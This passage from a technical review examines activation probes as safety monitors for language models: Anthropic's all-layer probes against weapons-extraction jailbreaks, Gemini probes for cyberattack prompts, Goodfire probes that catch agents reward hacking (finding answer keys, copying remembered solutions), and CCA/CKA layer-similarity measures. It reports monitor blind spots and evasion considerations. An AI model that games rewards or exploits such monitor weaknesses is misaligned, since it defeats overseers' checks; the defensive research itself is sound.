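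Each change helped on its own, and the probe with neither missed the most attacks. Two other losses, which train on the highest probability so far in the response, also did worse than the weighted loss. The main probe learned from a larger classifier's graded scores, but training on yes-or-no labels from Anthropic's synthetic data gave similar results.

### All layers against fewer layers

Cunningham and colleagues tested these probes on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract weapons information. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful answer without triggering a flag at any point. The probe that used all layers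 had the lowest rate, about 1.4%, and every smaller selection of layers did worse.

Cunningham and colleagues call the improvement substantial, whereas averaging five layers raised AUROC by only 0.002 in LayerMix. The choice of measure could explain part of the contrast, because a gain that barely changes AUROC can remove many of the misses at a very strict threshold. Suppose that scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, as in the earlier toy models. A false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 above the harmless average, so a detector with separation $d'$ misses a share $\Phi(3.09-d')$ of the harmful cases. With $d'=5.06$, it misses 2.4%. Averaging six equally good layers whose errors correlate at 0.9 would raise $d'$ by about 4%, to 5.29, and cut the misses by two fifths, to 1.4%. AUROC would rise only from 0.9998 to 0.9999.

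The amount of training data probably matters too. Overfitting may be why Lee and colleagues' concatenation probe, trained on a few thousand examples, did worse than a probe on the middle layer alone. Anthropic's probe seems to have had enough data, since it was trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges and adding more didn't improve it.

The result still doesn't show how much of the gain comes from extra layers and how much from extra parameters. A linear probe has one weight for every number it receives, so adding layers also adds parameters. Researchers could separate the two effects by compressing all the layers into a vector as wide as one layer, or by giving a small neural network on one layer as many weights as the all-layer probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran neither comparison, so extra parameters may explain part of the gain, as in Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors.

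The experiment also doesn't show that using fewer layers must do worse. A model with dozens of layers has too many possible subsets to test them all, and a better-chosen handful might come close to 1.4%. Small differences would also be hard to detect. If the rate covers all 7,000 attempts, 1.4% is about 100 successes, which would give a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points if the attempts were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because one person can contribute many similar attempts.

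The fixed test set also limits the conclusion. It contains attempts by new people, which is a useful distribution shift, but they concern the same kinds of weapons as the training data. An all-layer probe might be harder to evade than a single-layer one, since an attacker would have to change more activations at once, or easier, since it has more weights to exploit. The test set can't be used to determine which, because nobody had adapted the attempts to the probe under test.

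### Combining the probe with a text classifier

The all-layer probe did better than Anthropic's smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which a threshold set on everyday chat wouldn't reveal. Cunningham and colleagues then combined detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their scores before the logistic function:

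$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2 .$$

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either alone. They also beat the combination of the two text classifiers, which costs more to run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is because the probe and the Haiku classifier make more independent errors. On the attack attempts, their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of the two text classifiers.

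The formula for averaging layers also applies to a pair of detectors, and it suggests how much such a difference could matter. Suppose two equally good detectors each have $d'=5.06$, so that each alone misses 2.4% of harmful cases at the 0.1% threshold. Averaging their scores reduces the misses to 1.8% if their errors correlate at 0.9, and to 0.3% if they correlate at 0.5. These correlations are only illustrative. The measured correlations also don't reflect errors alone, because some attack attempts contain more harmful material than others, and any two good detectors will tend to score those higher.

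Activations can't contain anything the text lacks, as Gao's argument showed. The probe may instead benefit from using a more capable model, since its activations come from Claude Sonnet 4 while the text classifiers come from smaller models. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet might make errors as independent as the probe's, but it would take far more compute to run.

Cunningham and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each pair to minimise the attack success rate on the test data itself, which makes every pair look a little better than it would on new attacks. The bias is probably small, because fitting one number to thousands of exchanges causes little overfitting. Equal weights also did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

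The deployed system uses nearly equal weights. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier examines the exchange and the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, for example, the final score is −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score. The classifier will decide more cases than the probe, despite its slightly smaller weight, if its scores typically spread over a wider range.

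### Traffic, refusals and computing cost

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second-stage Haiku classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so the system would have blocked at most 0.05% of harmless requests.

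Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, had refused 0.38%. But two later systems without probes refused only 0.038% and 0.036%, so adding the probe didn't lower the refusal rate further. It did reduce computation, which Cunningham and colleagues put at roughly a fortieth of that needed to run a single text classifier on all traffic, and an eighth of that needed for a two-stage system with two text classifiers.

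We can reconstruct the eightfold saving from their description of the earlier two-stage system. Its first stage, a small language model that checked all traffic, used 77% of the compute. The second stage handled about 10% of the traffic and used the other 23%. Replacing the small language model with a probe that needs almost no compute removes the 77%. Sending 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage instead of 10% cuts the remaining 23% to about 13%, or an eighth of the original compute.

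A probe on one layer would have saved almost as much, if it could have kept the second stage's share of traffic equally low. The saving comes from reusing activations that Claude computes anyway, and the number of layers makes very little difference to it. At each token, a linear probe on all layers performs one multiplication and one addition for every number it receives:

$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2Ld ,$$

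where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width of the residual stream. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its open models, the version with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. An all-layer probe on it therefore needs $2\times80\times8{,}192 = 1{,}310{,}720$ operations per token, compared with 16,384 for a single-layer probe. Running the model itself takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. The all-layer probe adds about a thousandth of one per cent.

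Even a small separate text classifier needs much more computation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion parameters for Google's 4-billion-parameter model, excluding the embedding and the image encoder. By the same rule, that model needs about 6.4 billion operations per token, or 4,900 times as many as the all-layer probe on Llama.

Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic, at least during training. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one token's activations across all layers contain 655,360 numbers. At two bytes each, that is 1.3 megabytes per token, so a 20,000-token exchange would take up 26 gigabytes, compared with about a third of a gigabyte for one layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving activations in and out of storage took far longer than recomputing them, so they recomputed them inside the training loop. They also trained several versions of the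 probe on each set of activations, so they didn't have to recompute the activations for each version.

In use, an all-layer linear probe doesn't need this memory. Its score is a sum of one dot product per layer, $\sum_\ell w_\ell\cdot h_\ell$, so the system can add each layer's contribution as soon as the model computes it and then discard the vector. A design such as CLAP, which attends over the layers, has to keep at least a shortened vector from each layer.

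Anthropic also paid people to attack each system. They found one serious way around the deployed system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier two-stage system. At the earlier rate, they would have had a 48% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts, so the lower rate isn't good evidence that the probe made the system harder to break.

### One layer and very long prompts

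Google DeepMind chose a different design for Gemini's cyberattack probes. Kramár and colleagues used only the activations from halfway through the model and focused on how the probe combines them across tokens. They list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. Their probes also run on users' prompts instead of Gemini's answers, so they don't have to classify a response while it is being generated.

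Length was a severe test, since the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and the training prompts were short. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes each token's activation through a small neural network, which produces a score $v_j$ and a positive attention weight $a_j$. It then averages the scores within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

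$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j} .$$

This is the calculation for one attention head, and the probe uses ten. A harmful passage produces the same high-scoring window whether the prompt has 200 tokens or a million. The table compares this probe with other probes on the same layer, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text. All figures are percentages.

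| Detector | False alarms, short everyday prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| Same, with long prompts in training | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.4 |
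| Highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

The weighted error also covers several other test sets. False alarms on everyday prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks, because attacks are rare in real traffic.

An ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, and the window reduced this to 3% without changing the layer or training on long prompts. Training on long prompts worked just as well but needed 22 times the computing resources, mainly because their activations don't fit in the memory of the processors used for training, even with only one layer. In a model with the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the activations for a million tokens would take up 16 gigabytes at one layer and 1.3 terabytes at all 80, so an operator who expects very long inputs has a practical reason to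 use few layers.

The probe in the table's second row learned from averages over the whole prompt, but in use it takes the highest value of a moving average, much as a streaming monitor does. It caught almost all the long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless conversations about security. A longer text gives the probe more chances to produce one high value, and training on whole-prompt averages does little to prevent this. Anthropic's weighted loss trains its probe on those high values. The Gemini result may overstate the problem because Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training for much larger probes. On other datasets, their linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression.

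The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs they kept relied on maximum scores over tokens, much like the ones they had devised by hand. But when training and test examples were of the same kind, attending over all tokens worked at least as well. The advantage of windows and maxima therefore seems specific to cases where test examples differ from training examples in ways such as length.

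Changing how the probe combined tokens helped less with conversations, where the selected probe still missed 26% of the attacks. The training data contained only 41 attacks spread over several turns, which may be part of the reason. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both a suitable design and varied training data to cope with many kinds of shift. Choosing the best of 100 random starting points for each design typically lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with a gap of 3.9 points between the linear average and the best design.

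They also combined a probe with a language model, but differently from Anthropic. Their system uses the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict replaces the probe's. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Anthropic's system keeps the probe's score in the final decision, which helps if the two detectors make independent errors. Neither group tested the other's rule for combining the detectors.

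Neither group has compared the two probes on the same data. Doing so would help settle whether reading more layers or having more parameters matters more. The small network in Gemini's probes has two layers of 100 units. On a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, it would have about 830,000 weights, somewhat more than the 655,000 of a linear probe on all 80 layers of Llama. If the two did equally well on unfamiliar data, with the same rule for combining tokens, Anthropic's gain from using all layers would more likely have come from the extra weights.

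### Monitoring agents for reward hacking

The interpretability company Goodfire has applied probes to a far more common problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, did this in 50–96% of their attempts at tasks from three agent benchmarks. The count is broad and includes cases where a model copied a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem itself.

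Goodfire first looked for a signal of reward hacking in the activations by computing a mean-shift direction, like Lee and colleagues' for hallucinations, from simple synthetic code examples. To check what this direction represented, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests, and another describes an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither passage contains code, so the direction must represent something more general than the style of the training examples.

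Goodfire's probes for the signal caught cases that a language model monitoring the agents' written reasoning had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data. Goodfire's main findings are about this transfer and don't include a comparison between one layer and several. They show that simple training examples are sometimes enough for a probe to generalise, though they weren't in many of the deception experiments.

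Reward hacking is also easier to monitor because it is so common. Suppose a probe catches 80% of cases and raises false alarms on 5% of honest attempts. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, 94% of its alarms are correct. If the probe were equally accurate on a danger that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the rate considered earlier, almost every alarm would be false. A developer could therefore use a fairly crude probe to find the training tasks that agents most often cheat on, even if the same probe would be useless for blocking weapons requests.

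## Measuring how similar layers and models are with CCA and CKA

Combining layers helps most when their probes make different mistakes. Measuring this directly requires labelled examples and a trained probe for each layer. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA), the score on which Gahtan and colleagues base their effective depth, need only the activations. If either could predict which layers make different mistakes, an operator could choose layers before labelling anything. But the two measures can give very different scores for the same pair of layers, mostly because they treat directions with little variance differently.

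### Canonical correlation analysis, step by step

Suppose we run the same $n$ texts through a model and record one activation per text at each of two layers. This gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension. CCA finds one direction in each layer such that the texts' projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The calculation has four steps:

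1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, then compute the covariances within each layer, $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$, and between the layers, $\Sigma_{XY}$.
2. Whiten each layer, which means rescaling it so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two dimensions correlate.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the whitened cross-covariance:

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}=U\Lambda V^\top .$$

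4. Read the canonical correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$ off the diagonal of $\Lambda$. They lie between 0 and 1. The matching directions are $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}u_i$ in the first layer and $\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}v_i$ in the second, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are columns of $U$ and $V$.

For a small example, take two layers of width 2. Both represent a text's topic, with a variance of 100, and contain a weak deception signal, with a variance of 1, but they store the two in opposite order. Between the layers, the topic signals correlate at 0.9 and the deception signals at 0.2, and topic has nothing to do with deception. Then

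$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_{YY}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_{XY}=\begin{pmatrix}0&90\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitening divides each entry of $\Sigma_{XY}$ by the standard deviations of the two dimensions involved, so 90 becomes $90/(10\times10)=0.9$ and 0.2 stays at 0.2. These are the singular values. The first pair of directions matches the first dimension of one layer with the second dimension of the other, so CCA has found the topic signal in both layers.

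CCA gives the same correlations if we rotate, stretch or mix the dimensions of either layer, as long as the change is invertible. If the change turns $Y$ into $YA$, then $Ys=(YA)(A^{-1}s)$ for any direction $s$, so every projection is still available and the best correlations stay the same. A linear probe without a penalty on its weights has the same property, because multiplying its weights by $A^{-1}$ gives the same predictions. Adding a penalty removes this property, because using a signal with a tiny variance takes a large weight, which the penalty discourages.

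This flexibility makes CCA useless when there are too few examples. With 2,000 texts and a width of 4,096, each projection is a list of 2,000 numbers that average zero, and a layer normally has enough dimensions to produce any such list. Every direction in one layer therefore has an exact match in the other, so all 1,999 canonical correlations equal 1. They would still equal 1 if we shuffled the texts in one layer or replaced its activations with random numbers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves that every measure with CCA's invariance has this problem once the width reaches the number of examples.

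CCA needs many more examples than dimensions. With $n$ examples, two unrelated layers of width $d$ have a mean squared canonical correlation of about $d/(n-1)$ by chance. At a width of 4,096, this is about 0.5 with 8,192 examples, and lowering it to 0.05 would take about 82,000.

### SVCCA, projection weighting and CKA

The first fix to CCA was to discard directions with little variance. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) keeps just enough of each layer's highest-variance directions to explain 99% of its variance, runs CCA on those, and averages the correlations. In one image classifier, 25 directions chosen this way gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer, so most of the discarded directions were of little use for that task.

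Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, instead keep every direction and weight the correlations. They had noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had settled, which suggested that those directions were noise. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle| ,$$

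where $h_i$ is the list of projections onto the $i$-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the first layer's activity.

CKA starts from the texts. It takes the dot product of every pair of texts within each layer, which gives two tables of $n\times n$ numbers, and measures how well the tables agree. For the common linear version, Kornblith and colleagues show that this reduces to

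$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example above, this gives $(90^2+0.2^2)/(100^2+1^2)=0.81$. Rotating a layer or rescaling all of it equally doesn't change CKA, but stretching a single dimension does.

The table shows how the four measures respond to two changes in the example. In the first, the layers share the deception signal completely. In the second, that signal is ten times larger in the second layer but otherwise the same as before.

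| Measure | Original example | Deception signals correlate at 1.0 | Deception signal ten times larger in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PWCCA | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| CKA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The first change matters a great deal to a deception monitor, because a second copy of the same signal adds nothing, but this change raises CKA by only 0.0001. SVCCA doesn't change, because topic explains just over 99% of the variance in the first layer, so SVCCA discards the deception signal there. The second change makes no difference to a well-trained, unpenalized probe, but it lowers CKA considerably.

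Kornblith and colleagues also show that adding a penalty to CCA produces a range of measures, with CCA at one end and CKA at the other. It may help to think of CCA as comparing what unpenalised probes could use and CKA as comparing what heavily penalised probes would mostly use, with real probes falling in between.

### Layers and widths in image networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of an image network trained from different random starting points. A good measure should rate each layer in one copy as most similar to the layer at the same position in another. CKA did this 99.3% of the time, while the best CCA measure did it 15.1% of the time. When they repeated the test with translation transformers, all the measures did better than chance, so CCA's failure was partly specific to the image network.

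They then built much deeper networks by repeating each layer. In the network with eight times the original depth, more than half of the layers had a high CKA with the last layer. Linear classifiers trained separately on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This gives some support to choosing a monitor's layers by CKA, since linear classifiers did no better on the layers that looked redundant, though classifiers on different layers may still have made different mistakes.

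In networks with a residual stream, activations recorded after each addition to the stream resembled one another, but activations from inside the blocks did not. Raghu and colleagues had also found that skip connections make layers similar to earlier ones. This may be why Guo and colleagues' probes on attention heads, whose outputs come before the addition, made errors that were less correlated than those of LayerMix's probes.

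Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five image networks at several widths and found that the networks within a group learned more similar representations as width increased. The groups with the most similar networks were also the most accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and test accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA, and the layers nearest the input became similar at smaller widths than later layers did.

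### Blocks of similar layers in language models

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of layer similarity in language models. To find out which layers a developer could remove, Usama and Jung averaged each text's activations over its tokens and computed CKA between all pairs of layers in 13 models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. The layers typically form an early block, a large middle block of very similar layers, and a late block.

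Usama and Jung emphasise that, among layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8, there are 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones. Because a model has far more non-adjacent pairs overall, the table gives the same counts as shares of all possible pairs.

| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs with CKA of at least 0.8 | Non-adjacent pairs with CKA of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 (100%) |
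| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 27 of 27 | 327 of 351 (93%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 34 of 35 | 336 of 595 (56%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 | 200 of 1,081 (19%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 (19%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 37 of 39 | 158 of 741 (21%) |

Adjacent layers are nearly always similar, and the models differ mainly in how similar their distant layers are. In Gemma-2-2B, even the first and last layers have a CKA score of at least 0.8, while in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen models about four fifths of the distant pairs score below 0.8. If CKA is a good guide, combining distant layers should help much more in those Qwen models than in Gemma.

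The distance between two layers is also only a rough guide to how similar they are. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first three layers and the last nine form one group that excludes the middle layers. This could happen if a few dimensions are very large in the middle layers but not at either end.

The groups seem to have some practical meaning. Usama and Jung halved the number of layers by keeping one from each group, then briefly retrained the models. In 12 of the 13 models, the shortened version predicted text better than one made by a standard method, which removes the layers that change their input least. However, they used CKA to form the groups in only four models and cosine similarity in the rest. The test also shows which computations a model can do without, whereas a monitor leaves all of them in place.

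*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's CKA map looks much the same on different datasets, while different models have distinct maps. An operator would therefore probably need only one map per model, but couldn't use it to choose layers for a particular danger. That choice can matter, since in the experiments on Liars' Bench the better of two depths depended on the kind of lie.

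### Strong middle layers

CKA doesn't measure how useful a layer is. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested usefulness in *Layer by Layer* by using each layer's activations for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2–16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

They explain this with entropy, which measures how evenly the activations vary across directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$, the entropy is

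$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

which is zero when everything varies along a single direction. Within a prompt, the tokens' entropy dips in the middle layers of models that predict the next token. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters about the text. The dip appears mostly after a layer adds its update to the residual stream, and the attention and feed-forward outputs retain much more variety beforehand.

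In Pythia, a family of open models, the dip deepened as model size increased from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. If the variation between texts is also more concentrated in the middle layers, CKA would depend on even fewer directions there and be least informative about the layers where probes tend to work best.

### Similarity and scale

Usama and Jung's counts suggest that distant layers overlap less in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the share of similar non-adjacent pairs falls from 56% at 3 billion parameters to 19% at 14 billion, and the larger of the two Llama models also has a lower share than the smaller. In Qwen3, the share falls from 39% at 1.7 billion to 19% at 4 billion and then stays about level. This is compatible with the earlier finding that adjacent layers become more alike as models grow, since smaller changes between adjacent layers can still add up to a larger total change.

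Comparing raw scores across model sizes is risky, though, because CKA rises with width even between unrelated representations (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). If the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions, chance gives a CKA of roughly $k/(n+k)$ for $n$ texts. For random activations of width 4,096 and 2,000 texts, that is 0.67. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, and 20 directions would give only 0.01. The bias also runs opposite to the trend in the Qwen2.5 models, since greater width would normally raise the larger models' scores.

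Depth causes another bias. Researchers often summarise two models by their most similar pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs from which to pick a lucky maximum. Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the texts in one model many times and recomputing the final score. They then set the zero point at $\tau$, a value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

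The correction reduces a raw score of 0.80 with $\tau=0.67$ to 0.39. Gröger and colleagues applied it to the claim that language and vision models grow more alike as they improve. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better models are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but not clearly in their overall geometry.

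Layers within a model can also look less similar when compared by nearest neighbours than by CKA. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) recorded 24 models' activations at the last token of 2,048 web texts. For one text about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B share none of their ten nearest neighbours. The difference between depths held across the 24 models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Yet in Usama and Jung's survey, 81% of this Llama model's non-adjacent layer pairs had a CKA of at least 0.8. The two studies treat tokens differently, which may explain part of the contrast. But two layers can easily have a similar broad arrangement of texts, which dominates CKA, and still differ in which texts are closest.

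### What similarity predicts about combining layers

Judging by the maps, adding a neighbouring layer should improve a monitor only a little. LayerMix gained very little from averaging mostly adjacent layers, which supports this. Distant layers should offer more independent evidence, at least in models whose maps have clearly separate blocks. Guo and colleagues gained more by averaging over the full depth of the model, which is consistent with this, although their use of attention heads may explain much of the gain.

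But layers that are very different from the best one also tend to be worse. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examined all 12 layers of ten copies of BERT, an older language model. The less similar a layer was to the best one, as measured by CKA, the less accurate a sentiment probe on it tended to be (rank correlation 0.905).

Adding a weak layer to a plain average can make it worse. By the earlier formula for two unequal layers, averaging Lee and colleagues' quarter-depth layer with the best one would help on TruthfulQA only if the correlation between their errors were below 0.41. On the dialogue datasets, where the quarter-depth layer was relatively stronger, a correlation below 0.79 would be enough. An operator can't use a CKA score to check whether a pair of layers meets either condition, because CKA doesn't estimate the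 correlation between errors.

### High similarity without the same function

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the measures respond to changes that affect a probe's accuracy. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, and tracked the sentiment probe's accuracy. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. With CKA, the change became detectable only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). With PWCCA, it became detectable after they had deleted about 55% of the components, when accuracy was still 75%.

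PWCCA had the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to random differences. It rated the seventh layers of two such copies as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. Such a measure could make every layer appear to add new evidence.

Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into a benchmark. The table shows rank correlations between each measure's distances and differences in accuracy. The measures include the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

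| What varied | Accuracy compared | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Deleted components and training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Inference on sentences built to defeat a shortcut | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.551 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Inference with antonyms | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.243 |
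| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Inference with numbers | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.071 |

The measures do much worse in the last three rows, which concern unfamiliar data. Those rows are based on whole-model accuracy, so a monitor's probe could behave differently, but they give little reason to expect that similarity on ordinary text will predict which layers stay useful for monitoring after a distribution shift.

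*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger benchmark, compared 24 measures on six tests and found none that was best at everything. CKA ranked first overall for language models but eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even for language models, it did poorly on some tests. For BERT on a sentiment task, CKA had a correlation of 0.96 with the distance between layers but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. It was also poor at separating models that had learned to rely on a planted shortcut to different degrees, scoring 0.38 where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for three measures based on nearest neighbours. This weakness matters for monitoring because probes that learn shortcuts are one of the main reasons monitors fail on new data.

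Current models can also have a very high CKA and very different abilities. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, compared Qwen3-4B with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The models' middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, yet the models scored 82.9% and 24.5% on a set of mathematics problems, a gap that the later layers could partly explain. Yang and colleagues traced the high similarity to a few dimensions with enormous values, which they found in all five models they examined. When they masked those dimensions, the cosine similarity, a related score computed after projecting one model's activations into the other's space, fell from 0.88 to 0.29.

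Training the small model to match the large one's activations at every layer improved its mathematics score at first. The score then fell by about 35 points while the similarity continued to rise from 0.97 to 0.98. A higher similarity therefore did not show that the small model had acquired more of the large one's ability.

### Danger signals with little variance

Massive dimensions are an extreme case of a general property of CKA. Written in terms of principal components, the formula is

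$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances of the two layers' components, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ contain the texts' scores on those components, scaled to length 1. If two layers have the same components, each one counts in proportion to its squared variance. A component with a tenth of the variance therefore has a hundredth of the influence.

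Suppose a danger signal is a component that accounts for 3% of the variance in each of two layers, more than Lee and colleagues' hallucination direction did, and the largest component accounts for half. Even if the danger signals in the two layers were completely unrelated, CKA would be at least 0.996 if everything else were identical. The layers would look like near-duplicates to an operator, although the second could provide independent evidence about the danger.

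Low similarity can also mislead. In the two-dimensional example, enlarging the deception signal in one layer lowered CKA from 0.81 to 0.57 without adding any information. Wolfram and Schein found that many of the ice-climbing text's neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Two layers can differ because a feature like this dominates the geometry of one of them, and that difference doesn't help a deception monitor.

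Removing the massive dimensions or giving every dimension the same variance before computing CKA would reduce these problems, but neither step identifies the directions a monitor needs. CCA gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones, and it returns directions that can define a subspace for a monitor. However, it needs far more texts than CKA.

Once an operator has labelled data, a simpler method is to train a probe on each candidate layer and correlate the probes' scores on held-out examples, separately for dangerous and harmless ones. This gives the $r$ in the averaging formula directly. With 200 examples in a class, the standard error is about 0.05 for a true correlation of 0.5 and 0.01 for one of 0.9, which is precise enough to tell a redundant layer from a useful one. CKA maps are then mainly useful for narrowing down the candidate layers when a model has many.

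A low correlation on familiar data doesn't guarantee that two layers will do better than one on new data, because probes on distant layers may have learned the same superficial feature.

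## Restricting a monitor to a subspace that transfers

If probes on different layers have all learned the same superficial feature, averaging them won't help. An operator could instead restrict the probes by projecting the activations onto a small subspace that excludes superficial features. CCA could be used to choose this subspace without labels, by keeping the directions that two layers share. No published study seems to have tested this as a safety monitor for a language model, and the theory behind this approach gives some reasons to doubt that layers suit the purpose. The best evidence that a small subspace can help comes from experiments on principal components within a single layer.

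### Building a monitor from shared directions

Foster, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *Multi-View Dimensionality Reduction via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give a general recipe for data that come in two "views", such as two photographs of the same object. With two layers as the views of a text, it would have four steps:

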